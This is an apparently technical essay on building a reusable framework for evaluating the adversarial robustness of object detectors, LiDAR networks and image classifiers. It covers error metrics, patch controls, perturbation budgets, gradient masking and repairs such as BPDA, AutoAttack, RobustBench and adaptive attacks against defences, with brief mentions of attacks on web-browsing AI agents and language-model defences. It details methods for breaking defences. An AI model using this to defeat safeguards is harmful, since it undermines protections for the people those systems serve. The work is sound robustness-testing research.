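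These rates can't identify a misplaced box. If a pedestrian's box slides sideways by half its width, its IoU falls to 0.33, and Armory counts one disappearance and one hallucination. The scheme by Bolya and colleagues would count this as a localisation error, which is a box with the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Its other categories are a wrong class, a wrong class in a poorly placed box, a duplicate, a box on the background and a missed object.

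Bolya and colleagues weigh each type of error by correcting only those errors and measuring how much the average precision rises. They start from the original output each time, because correcting the errors one after another gives too much weight to whichever type comes last, since a false box lowers precision more when few other false boxes remain. Their toolbox works from a file of predictions and requires no information about the model, so it suits a reusable framework. Armory's *Measurement Overview* lists a version of mAP based on it.

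### Models that write their boxes as text

A vision-language model usually gives no confidence scores with its boxes, so the boxes can't be ranked. If a model returns one correct box and one false box for a single object, the average precision is 1 if the correct box is ranked first and 0.5 if the false one is. *WasteBench* (2026) therefore reports precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, for these models instead of mAP. It scores detectors the same way after discarding boxes with a confidence below 0.25. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) instead counts errors in the six categories. Counting errors doesn't require confidence scores, but calculating Bolya and colleagues' weights does.

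Liang and colleagues scored every model on the same task, locating a person with a box. They kept only images with exactly one person, asked each vision-language model for a box in that model's usual format, and converted the answers to corner coordinates. A model passes if one of its boxes has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. An answer without a valid box counts as a failure.

This question puts eleven very different models on the same scale, but detectors' results depend on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues used typical settings of 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. In *WasteBench*, the open-vocabulary detector YOLOE missed most objects because most of its scores were below 0.25. A detector that gives low scores can look easy to attack for the same reason. False detections also don't count against a model, so a detector that reports a person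 in ten places passes if one of them is right.

### Grey patches and conditional success

A patch can hide a person just by covering them. To separate this effect from that of the pattern, Liang and colleagues ran each model on the same images with a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. They then calculated the conditional attack success rate:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

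G is the set of images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey patch. The value of f is 1 if the model fails on image i with the adversarial patch, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 images. It fails on 20 with the grey patch, and on the same 20 plus 40 more with the adversarial patch. The raw success rate is 60%. Subtracting the grey-patch failures gives 40%. The conditional rate counts only the 80 images on which the model did not fail with the grey patch, so it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The raw rate includes failures that any patch would cause. Subtraction removes those failures but still divides by all 100 images, including the 20 on which the adversarial pattern could not cause a new failure.

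Subtraction also doesn't account for which images failed. If the model failed with the adversarial patch on only 10 of the 20 images it failed on with the grey patch, and on 50 of the other 80, subtraction would still give 40%, but the conditional rate would be 62.5%.

Liang and colleagues argue that raw rates penalise models for precise boxes. When a patch covers the middle of a person, a tight box tends to lose overlap and fail the test, while a loose one may still pass. The conditional rate, however, is calculated from a different set of images for each model. On street scenes from the Waymo dataset, one vision-language model found the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of 999 images. Its conditional rate covers only the images it handles best, while another model's may cover many harder ones. A framework can reduce this problem by also comparing two models on the images that both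 got right with the grey patch.

*AdvScene* (2026) instead uses the same view without the adversarial patch as its baseline, and its "attack gain" measures the extra failures. This is closer to what a camera operator needs to know, since it doesn't matter to them whether a person escaped detection because of the patch's pattern or because the patch covered part of the person. *AdvScene* also reports results separately for different viewing conditions, so results from easy views don't obscure those from difficult ones.

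Comparing an adversarial patch with a plain grey one doesn't show whether any busy pattern would have worked as well. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* therefore tests a screen showing random noise as well as a blank screen. A reusable framework can generate both controls automatically, because neither requires any information from the model.

### Omission, substitution and displacement

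Liang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model returns no valid box. In a substitution, it returns a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. Each failure belongs to exactly one kind, so the three rates add up to the conditional success rate.

A box around the patch can't be counted as a detection of the person because its IoU with the person's box is too low. Each side of the patch is half the shorter side of the person's box, so for the 40 by 120 pixel pedestrian, the patch measures 20 by 20 pixels and the IoU is only 0.08.

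Separating missing boxes from displaced ones shows which results depend on the IoU threshold. A missing box fails at every threshold, while a slightly displaced box may pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.9. If displacement is common, the framework should report results at several thresholds.

According to Liang and colleagues, omission is the least dangerous kind of error because the rest of the system can detect that a box is missing. This is true if the system has already detected a person, as when it is following one. But an empty road also produces no box, so a vehicle may be unable to tell an omission from a clear road.

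### The size of the change

A success rate means little without a measure of how much the attack changed the input. Changes to individual pixels are usually measured with norms. If an attack changes three values by 3, 0 and −4, the L0 norm is 2 (the number of values changed), L1 is 7 (the total absolute change), L2 is 5 (the Euclidean length) and L∞ is 4 (the largest absolute change).

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) comes closer than any of these norms to measuring what a person would notice. It runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal values. After looking at examples, Winter and colleagues judged that changes are hard to see below an average LPIPS of about 0.2 and visible above 0.3, but they say a proper threshold would need further study. The score varies a lot between images, so an attack with an acceptable average may be obvious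 in some.

Patches need another measure, because their makers usually don't try to hide them. Winter and colleagues leave patches out of their benchmark for this reason. Size is the natural measure, but it also needs a definition. For example, the 20 by 20 patch above is half as wide as the pedestrian's box but covers 8.3% of its area. *AdvScene* sets its default patch size at 20% of the target object. A framework should record the patch's area as a share of both the object and the image.

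For LiDAR, Gkillas and colleagues use the Chamfer distance between the original cloud P and the altered cloud Q. A common version is

$$\text{CD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\min_{p \in P}\lVert p-q\rVert^2$$

which finds the nearest neighbour of each point in the other cloud and averages the squared distances. A larger value doesn't mean a stronger attack. On the KITTI data, moving points by up to 10 centimetres did almost the same damage to the detector SECOND as adding 300 points that could move up to half a metre, but the Chamfer distances were 0.0125 and only 0.0020. The average hides the new points among a very large number of unchanged ones.

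The last resources to record are queries and time. On one graphics card, Winter and colleagues needed an average of 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA. At those rates, 5,000 images take about one day with EBAD and nearly five with CAA. Times depend on the hardware, so the record should also include the number of model runs and gradient requests.

### One epsilon, several budgets

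Attack code usually calls its budget ε, but the same symbol can control different things. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to any pixel. In CAA it limits each step, and the steps add up. Winter and colleagues measured the finished images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and found these averages:

| Attack | ε | Largest pixel change (L∞) | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
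| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

With ε at 10, CAA's largest single change is more than four times EBAD's, though the two attacks are close by L2 and LPIPS. With ε at 30, CAA's largest single change is still greater than EBAD's, but EBAD distorts the image more. No single setting of ε would make the comparison fair by every measure.

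Winter and colleagues consider OSFD the clearest evidence against L∞, because it has the smallest maximum change and a higher LPIPS than EBAD at 10. But they measured OSFD's L∞ at the attack's own image size, and its L2 and LPIPS after resizing the image back to its original size. Resizing alters an image even without an attack, so this may account for part of OSFD's higher LPIPS.

In Gkillas and colleagues' LiDAR tests, ε is a few centimetres when the attack moves points and up to 0.7 metres when it adds them. This is another reason to record the measured change as well as the ε setting. The scoring code should measure that change on the exact input the model received.

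### Curves, classes and confidence intervals

Even when the budget is measured correctly, a result at one budget shows a model's robustness only at that budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some studies report attack success at a fixed budget and others report the median change an attack needs to succeed, so their results can't be compared directly. For a classifier, a curve of accuracy against budget provides both measures. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that such curves should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

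Models that look almost equally robust at one perturbation budget can differ widely at a larger one. When Gkillas and colleagues removed 0.5% of the points from KITTI scans, SECOND kept 83.15% of its mAP and PointPillars kept 80.25%. When they removed 1%, SECOND kept 74.18% and PointPillars kept 62.07%.

The range of budgets has to suit the models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how often models that withstand one budget fail at a larger one. Its step from 0.30 to 0.40 was little use for comparing models, because most of them already failed at 0.40. Several budgets whose effects range from almost nothing to total failure are more informative than a single very large budget.

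Results for each class matter because mAP gives every class the same weight. If a detector has an average precision of 80% on each of ten classes and an attack reduces the pedestrian class to zero, the mAP falls only to 72%. It would fall by the same amount if every class lost eight points, which would harm pedestrian detection far less.

Many published tests are also too small to rank models reliably. On Liang and colleagues' 41 photographs of people in patterned shirts, the conditional rate was 2.5% (1 failure in 40) for MiniCPM-V 4.6 and 14.6% (6 in 41) for LFM2.5-VL-3B. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.4% to 13% and 7% to 28%, so the difference could be due to chance.

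For detectors, a framework should calculate the interval by resampling whole images, since objects in the same image often fail together. Armory's 20 street scenes should therefore count as 20 samples, even though they contain many objects. Resampling images doesn't account for randomness in training the attack, however. Liang and colleagues trained one patch for each model, and a different random start might have produced a stronger or weaker one. Repeating the training a few times would show how much the score depends on the random start.

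## When an attack fails, is the model robust or was the test weak?

If an attack barely lowers a detector's accuracy, there may be no damaging input within the budget, or the attack may have missed it, and the score is the same in both cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all supposedly robust to an attacker with full access to the model. Seven mainly made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other one partially.

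### How gradient masking stops PGD

PGD changes each input value according to the sign of its gradient, and gradient masking makes these gradients unreliable. If a gradient is zero, the value doesn't change, and if the gradient's sign is random, the steps mostly cancel out. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches another way can find them.

Athalye and colleagues describe three gradient problems that can make an attack fail. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the model contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the model uses randomness. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, which shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

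Gradients can also disappear by accident. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 110 higher than the other. The probability of the wrong class is then e⁻¹¹⁰, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't hold a positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both zero, and PGD returns the image it started with, however many steps it takes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two ordinary classifiers trained on voting data and traces the problem to this kind of numerical error.

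One solution is to compute the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities. A common choice is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model's overconfidence doesn't make the ratio's gradient vanish.

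The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to attack a classifier whose defence made it extremely confident. The classifier's accuracy was 99% when the attack used cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used DLR loss. Against another defence, which rejects suspicious inputs, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Because neither loss was stronger against both defences, a framework should run both.

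### Repairing the gradient

If a model uses randomness, the tester can average its gradient over several runs, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z[L(x,z)] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L(x, z_t)$$

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier that adds random noise to its own weights. Under ordinary PGD, the classifier's accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, each computed with a fresh draw of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had seemed to add almost ten points of robustness, but the noisy classifier was easier to fool than the plain one.

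Averaging 25 gradients reduces the random error to about a fifth, but takes 25 times as many gradient computations. With ten steps and five restarts, as in this test, that is 1,250 gradients per image instead of 50.

For a step with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a function g rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network f. The derivative of g is zero almost everywhere, but g(x) is close to x, so BPDA treats the derivative as 1:

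$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If a pixel has the value 0.52, g rounds it to 0.533. The attack computes the gradient of f at 0.533 and uses it to change the original 0.52.

More generally, the tester uses the real step to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. In some of the cases Athalye and colleagues tried, using the approximation for both was many times less effective or didn't work at all. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

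Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to attack a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG. The defence's designers had attacked the network without the compression and then tested the resulting images on the full system. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that test, accuracy stayed at 74%. With BPDA and a stronger attack, it fell to about 1%.

A tester could try the same approach on the LiDAR detector PointPillars, whose gradient doesn't capture the effect of a point crossing into another column. The tester would spread each point smoothly across nearby columns instead of assigning it to just one, but only when computing the gradient.

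A reusable framework can average gradients without knowing anything about the model, since the engine only has to request the gradient repeatedly. But the model must draw new noise each time, so averaging would not help if the loader fixed the random seed. BPDA is harder to automate because someone has to know which step to replace and write the replacement into the model adapter.

### One attack, several versions

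The attack code may be poor even if the gradients are good. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original authors. It tested only image classifiers, five on the small images of CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet.

*AttackBench* limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image. Model runs and gradient computations each count as queries, so the limit allows 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the queries. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack stalls without crashing. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example the attack has found.

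The study's main score, optimality, covers a range of perturbation budgets:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and A is the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. A* is the same area for an ideal attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image. ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero. For example, if ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A* is 4 and A is 5, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%. The final score is the average over the models. Because the ideal attack is built from the attacks tested, a stronger attack could exist even if the score is 100%.

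Versions of APGD scored very differently:

| Data | Measure of size | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to ART's default of five random restarts, compared with one in the original code. Because APGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, *AttackBench* has to run it at several budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds. The extra restarts use up the allowed queries before it can try the smaller budgets. But the 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD designed for the L1 measure, so restarts may not explain the whole gap. A tester who uses ART at a single budget, with no query limit, has no reason to avoid the extra restarts.

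For the ImageNet gap, Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss while AdvLib used the DLR loss. They ran every attack with its default settings, so the scores show what a tester gets without tuning. An expert might do much better with the same library.

They also say they found five programming errors, but they list only three, all of which cause crashes. The original code of an attack called BB crashes if its starting points don't all fool the model. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool fails when a label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's version of FMN fails during projection. The last item on the list is a feature missing from the other libraries, since only AdvLib lets fixed-budget attacks use a different budget for each image.

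Pintor and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks that is more harmful than a crash because it doesn't alert the tester. All four libraries returned the last input the attack reached, even if it failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. The run would seem normal, and the tester would think the model was robust. A reusable framework can fix this for every attack at once by saving the best result itself, as *AttackBench* does.

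### Two misleading results for object detectors

Winter and colleagues ran TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, on two implementations of the detector YOLOv3. On the implementation that came with the attack, mAP fell from 78.7% to 1.9%. On the one in MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors, it fell only from 75.8% to 59.5%. The gap was similar for the version of TOG that makes objects vanish, which left mAP at 17.2% on the first implementation and 66.9% on the second.

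Winter and colleagues present this as poor transfer between two implementations of the same model. An attack that used the gradients of MMDetection's YOLOv3 might have done just as much damage, so the result doesn't show that this implementation is more robust. Implementations with the same name can differ in weights and image preparation. The run record should therefore identify the exact weights and code of both the model that supplied the gradients and the model under test.

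Their second case is AFOG, an attack on the transformer-based detector DETR that could change each pixel by up to 30 on the 0-to-255 scale. AFOG resizes images before attacking them. DETR's mAP was 13.2% on the attacked images at that size, but rose to 66.6% when Winter and colleagues resized them back to their original dimensions.

Both figures are valid, but only the first applies to an attacker who can alter the image after resizing. Winter and colleagues call the attack brittle and leave it out of their benchmark, which makes sense for a study of transfer. But an attacker who knew about the resizing could include it in the optimisation, so 66.6% isn't good evidence that DETR is robust to such an attacker.

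### Why did PGD do worse than Square Attack?

Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet, a LiDAR segmentation network, on the SemanticKITTI driving scans. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the white-box attack PGD reduced mean IoU (mIoU) to 38.3, while the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 19.5. Even with a budget of 0.5, PGD reduced mIoU only to 34.7. A black-box attack doing more damage than a white-box one is a standard sign that the white-box attack is weak.

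Gkillas and colleagues nevertheless say white-box attacks give an upper bound on the risk. They present the Square Attack result as confirmation that LENet is vulnerable without gradient access, and don't discuss why PGD, a white-box attack, did worse.

PGD's small steps are a likely cause. Each step was 0.3/40, or 0.0075. If a value's gradient pointed up in 30 steps and down in 10, the value moved by only 20 × 0.0075 = 0.15, half the budget. Square Attack also had 1,000 queries, compared with PGD's 40 gradients. Gkillas and colleagues gave PGD slightly larger steps and a random start in their detection tests, but not here. In *AttackBench*, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

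However, the step size may not be the only cause. LENet's gradients could be misleading, or PGD could be focusing on pixels that are already misclassified, as it often does in segmentation. Running PGD again with steps four times as large would help separate these explanations. If mIoU then fell below 19.5, the original step size was the problem. If it stayed near 38, the tester should look at the gradients and the loss. The tester could also start PGD from the scan that Square Attack produced. If PGD can't improve on that scan at all, the gradients there are probably of little use.

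### Checks a framework can run automatically

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, an attack fails even with an unlimited budget, and a larger budget does not increase success. The LiDAR point-injection attack showed the last sign when it did less damage at 0.7 metres than at 0.5.

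A model can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. Popovic and colleagues tested a noisy classifier based on a defence with none of these signs, and only averaging the gradients exposed the masking. They recommend adding that test to the list, but warn that the longer list may still miss some cases.

Pintor and colleagues turned the main problems into six measurements that software can make:

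| Problem | How to detect it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | It varies by 10% or more on average over 100 points very close to the input | Average the gradients |
| Lost success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless input | Keep the best result |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
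| Failed transfer | The input fools a stand-in model but not the target | Include the whole target in the attack |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only about ten inputs and run before the main attack, since there is little point in running thousands of attacks with useless gradients. The next three use data from the attack itself. If these reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the framework runs the last check, again on a few inputs.

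Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 images for each. One defence had 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD and 0% against 100 steps. Another fell from 67% to 9% after they averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points, took more steps and kept the best result. As a control, they attacked an adversarially trained model, which had been trained on attacked images. This model triggered none of the six warnings and kept 48% accuracy.

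They also tested six published robust models with APGD. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, even with no budget limit. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't go on to find a better attack within the original budget. The failures are a good reason to investigate, but the published accuracies may still be nearly right.

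The checks need some changes for detectors. An attack meant to hide a pedestrian can raise the total loss just by moving the predicted box, so the framework should plot the number of pedestrians still detected alongside the loss. With an unlimited perturbation budget, a camera attack could paint the whole image grey, and a LiDAR attack could delete every point on the car. If an attack can't hide the object even then, the problem is in its search or its loss.

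#### Testing the attack on a model with a known weakness

The simplest check on an attack is to run it on an undefended model that it should break easily. This catches broken code, but not an attack that fails only on the target model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) solves this by planting adversarial examples in a copy of the target for the attack to find.

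One way to test an attack is to replace the network's last layer for each test image and keep the rest of the network. The new layer is trained to separate slightly altered versions of the image from versions at the edge of the perturbation budget. The versions at the edge get a different label from the original image, so they are adversarial examples by construction, and a good attack should find one. If a random search with a similar number of tries also finds one, the task is too easy.

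The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They describe the test for classifiers with a linear last layer. A detector also outputs boxes, so a framework would need a different planted weakness for each task.

#### Testing the gradient

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a test that takes very little compute: replace the model's gradient with random noise and rerun the attack. If the attack does about as well with noise, the real gradient gave it little useful information. A framework that requests gradients separately can run this test on any model without changing the adapter.

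*DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence, checks the size of the gradient and compares the gradient with small measured changes in the loss, using ten random directions and three step sizes for each input. The two agree closely. This is good evidence that the gradient is correct near the input, but PGD can still get stuck farther away.

A third measure estimates how much the attack could still gain. For an L∞ budget, it is

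$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 - (x - x_0)^{\top} g$$

where g is the gradient at the final input x, and x₀ is the original input. It is zero when every value with a non-zero gradient has already moved as far as the budget allows in the right direction. If a value has a gradient of 2 and has moved 0.15 of a permitted 0.3, it adds 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. This would show whether PGD's small steps left much of the budget unused on LENet, although a model with zero gradients would also score zero.

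*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses a measure of this kind to check for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the software flagged had masked gradients. This figure doesn't count masked models the software missed, which are the more dangerous errors in a security test.

#### Comparing attacks and reporting the result

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags a model if the black-box Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. The same rule would have flagged the LENet result. Pintor and colleagues object that black-box attacks are slow and may also miss the problem, so they prefer to inspect the gradient attack directly. A framework that already runs both kinds of attack can compare their results without running more attacks.

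Adding steps and restarts is also easy to automate. The framework can keep doubling the number of steps until the score stops falling, then repeat the attack from new random starting points. If the score stops falling but another check still gives a warning, the framework should mark the result as inconclusive.

The framework should base the final score on the strongest valid attack instead of an average. LENet's mIoU at a budget of 0.3 is at most 19.5, and averaging in the weaker PGD result would raise the reported figure to 28.9. A better attack could lower the mIoU below 19.5, and Pintor and colleagues warn that this remains possible even when none of their six checks finds a problem.

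## Can a fixed set of attacks stand in for an attacker who studies the defence?

If two suppliers of pedestrian detectors each choose the attacks they test against, the supplier with the weaker attacks may report the better score. A fixed set of attacks, run with the same settings on every model, makes the scores comparable. A tester can run it without an expert and repeat it after every update. But its attacks aren't tailored to a particular detector's defences, as they would be if an attacker had studied that detector.

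### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks on image classifiers. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines sometimes overestimated their models' robustness.

AutoAttack first runs APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best input so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check.

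AutoAttack then runs APGD nine more times, each time aiming at a different wrong class t, with a targeted form of the DLR loss:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

FAB runs next and looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label, again for nine classes. Square Attack runs last, with 5,000 queries. An image that survives every attack has withstood 19 gradient runs of 100 steps each as well as the queries.

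An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Athalye and colleagues had recommended this way of scoring:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a}\ c(a(x_i))$$

where c is 1 if the model is still correct after attack a, and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each fool half the images, but not the same half, this score is 0%, while the best single attack would give 50%.

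The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under each attack, which could change each pixel value by up to about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. One is the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, and another is a 2019 model by Wang and Zhang. The third, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps when the input changes slightly.

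| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A tester who used only a cross-entropy attack and Square Attack would have confirmed Wang and Zhang's published robustness figure, which was 40 points too high. The FAB attack left k-Winners-Take-All at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, but Square Attack worked well against it.

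Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without built-in randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher than reported, and that model's developers had run PGD with 180 restarts. For models with built-in randomness, Croce and Hein had to change the set of attacks by averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving out FAB. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not a definitive one.

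### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers based on AutoAttack. They run the attacks on each submitted model themselves, so developers can't choose weak settings. The paper covers more than 120 evaluations. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

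Developers still know exactly which attacks the model will face and can tune it to them. To limit this, RobustBench has a second column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. For the three models that led the CIFAR-10 ranking when the paper came out, an extra attack lowered the accuracy measured by AutoAttack by at most 0.06 points. That is encouraging, but the extra attack was also general-purpose and had not been designed for those models.

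The good record also depends on which models RobustBench accepts. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test works reliably on them. These exclusions are sensible for a ranking, but a tester who has to approve a vehicle can't exclude the model it will use. If the vehicle compresses each camera frame as a JPEG before detection, for example, the rounding step alone could disqualify the system under these rules.

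### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, from three leading conferences. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures, and in most cases the defence added no robustness.

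The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent, with a loss chosen for the particular defence. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

That loss is easy to get wrong. Suppose a defence has a classifier and an alarm that rejects suspicious images. Let *a* be how far an input is past the classifier's decision boundary, and *b* how far it is below the alarm's threshold, so that the attack succeeds only if both are positive. An input with *a* = 5 and *b* = −1 fools the classifier but sets off the alarm, while one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 succeeds. If the loss is *a* + *b*, the failed attack scores 4 and the successful one only 2. Using the smaller of *a* and *b* as the loss ranks them correctly.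 Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests its defence for the image-and-text model CLIP with an adaptive attack. The attack maximises the classification loss minus β times the amount by which the defence's alarm score exceeds its threshold. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 39.6% with β at 0, 27.2% at 0.1 and 34.7% at 1. A tester who tried only β = 1 would have overestimated the defence's accuracy under attack by at least 7.5 percentage points, and possibly more, since an untested weight might lower accuracy further.

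For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Tramèr and colleagues often used a different objective. They picked an ordinary image x* of another class and altered the attacked image until the network's internal values resembled those for x*:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert h(x') - h(x^*)\rVert^2$$

where h gives the values at a chosen layer. The alarm then has little to react to, because the network treats the input much as it would a normal image. With LiDAR-SHIELD, this attack would need a new loader whose loss compares the two sets of internal values.

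Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. This is strong evidence that a fixed set of attacks cannot stand in for an attacker who studies the defence, but weaker evidence against automation in general, since a program might try many strategies or write a new one.

Simple defences still look stronger against fixed attacks than against an attacker who targets them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested some on 60 screenshots of the kind that web-browsing AI agents read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. Defences for language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack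 success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification, a more elaborate defence, lasted longer. It adds random noise to the image, then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise, and the classifier receives only the cleaned image.

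Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual white-box attacks were suitable, since researchers had often tailored them to adversarially trained models. One obstacle was that the exact gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing the intermediate values for all of them took too much memory, so evaluators used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests insufficient. Its attack recomputes the intermediate values as needed, which gives the full gradient, and averages over many random draws.

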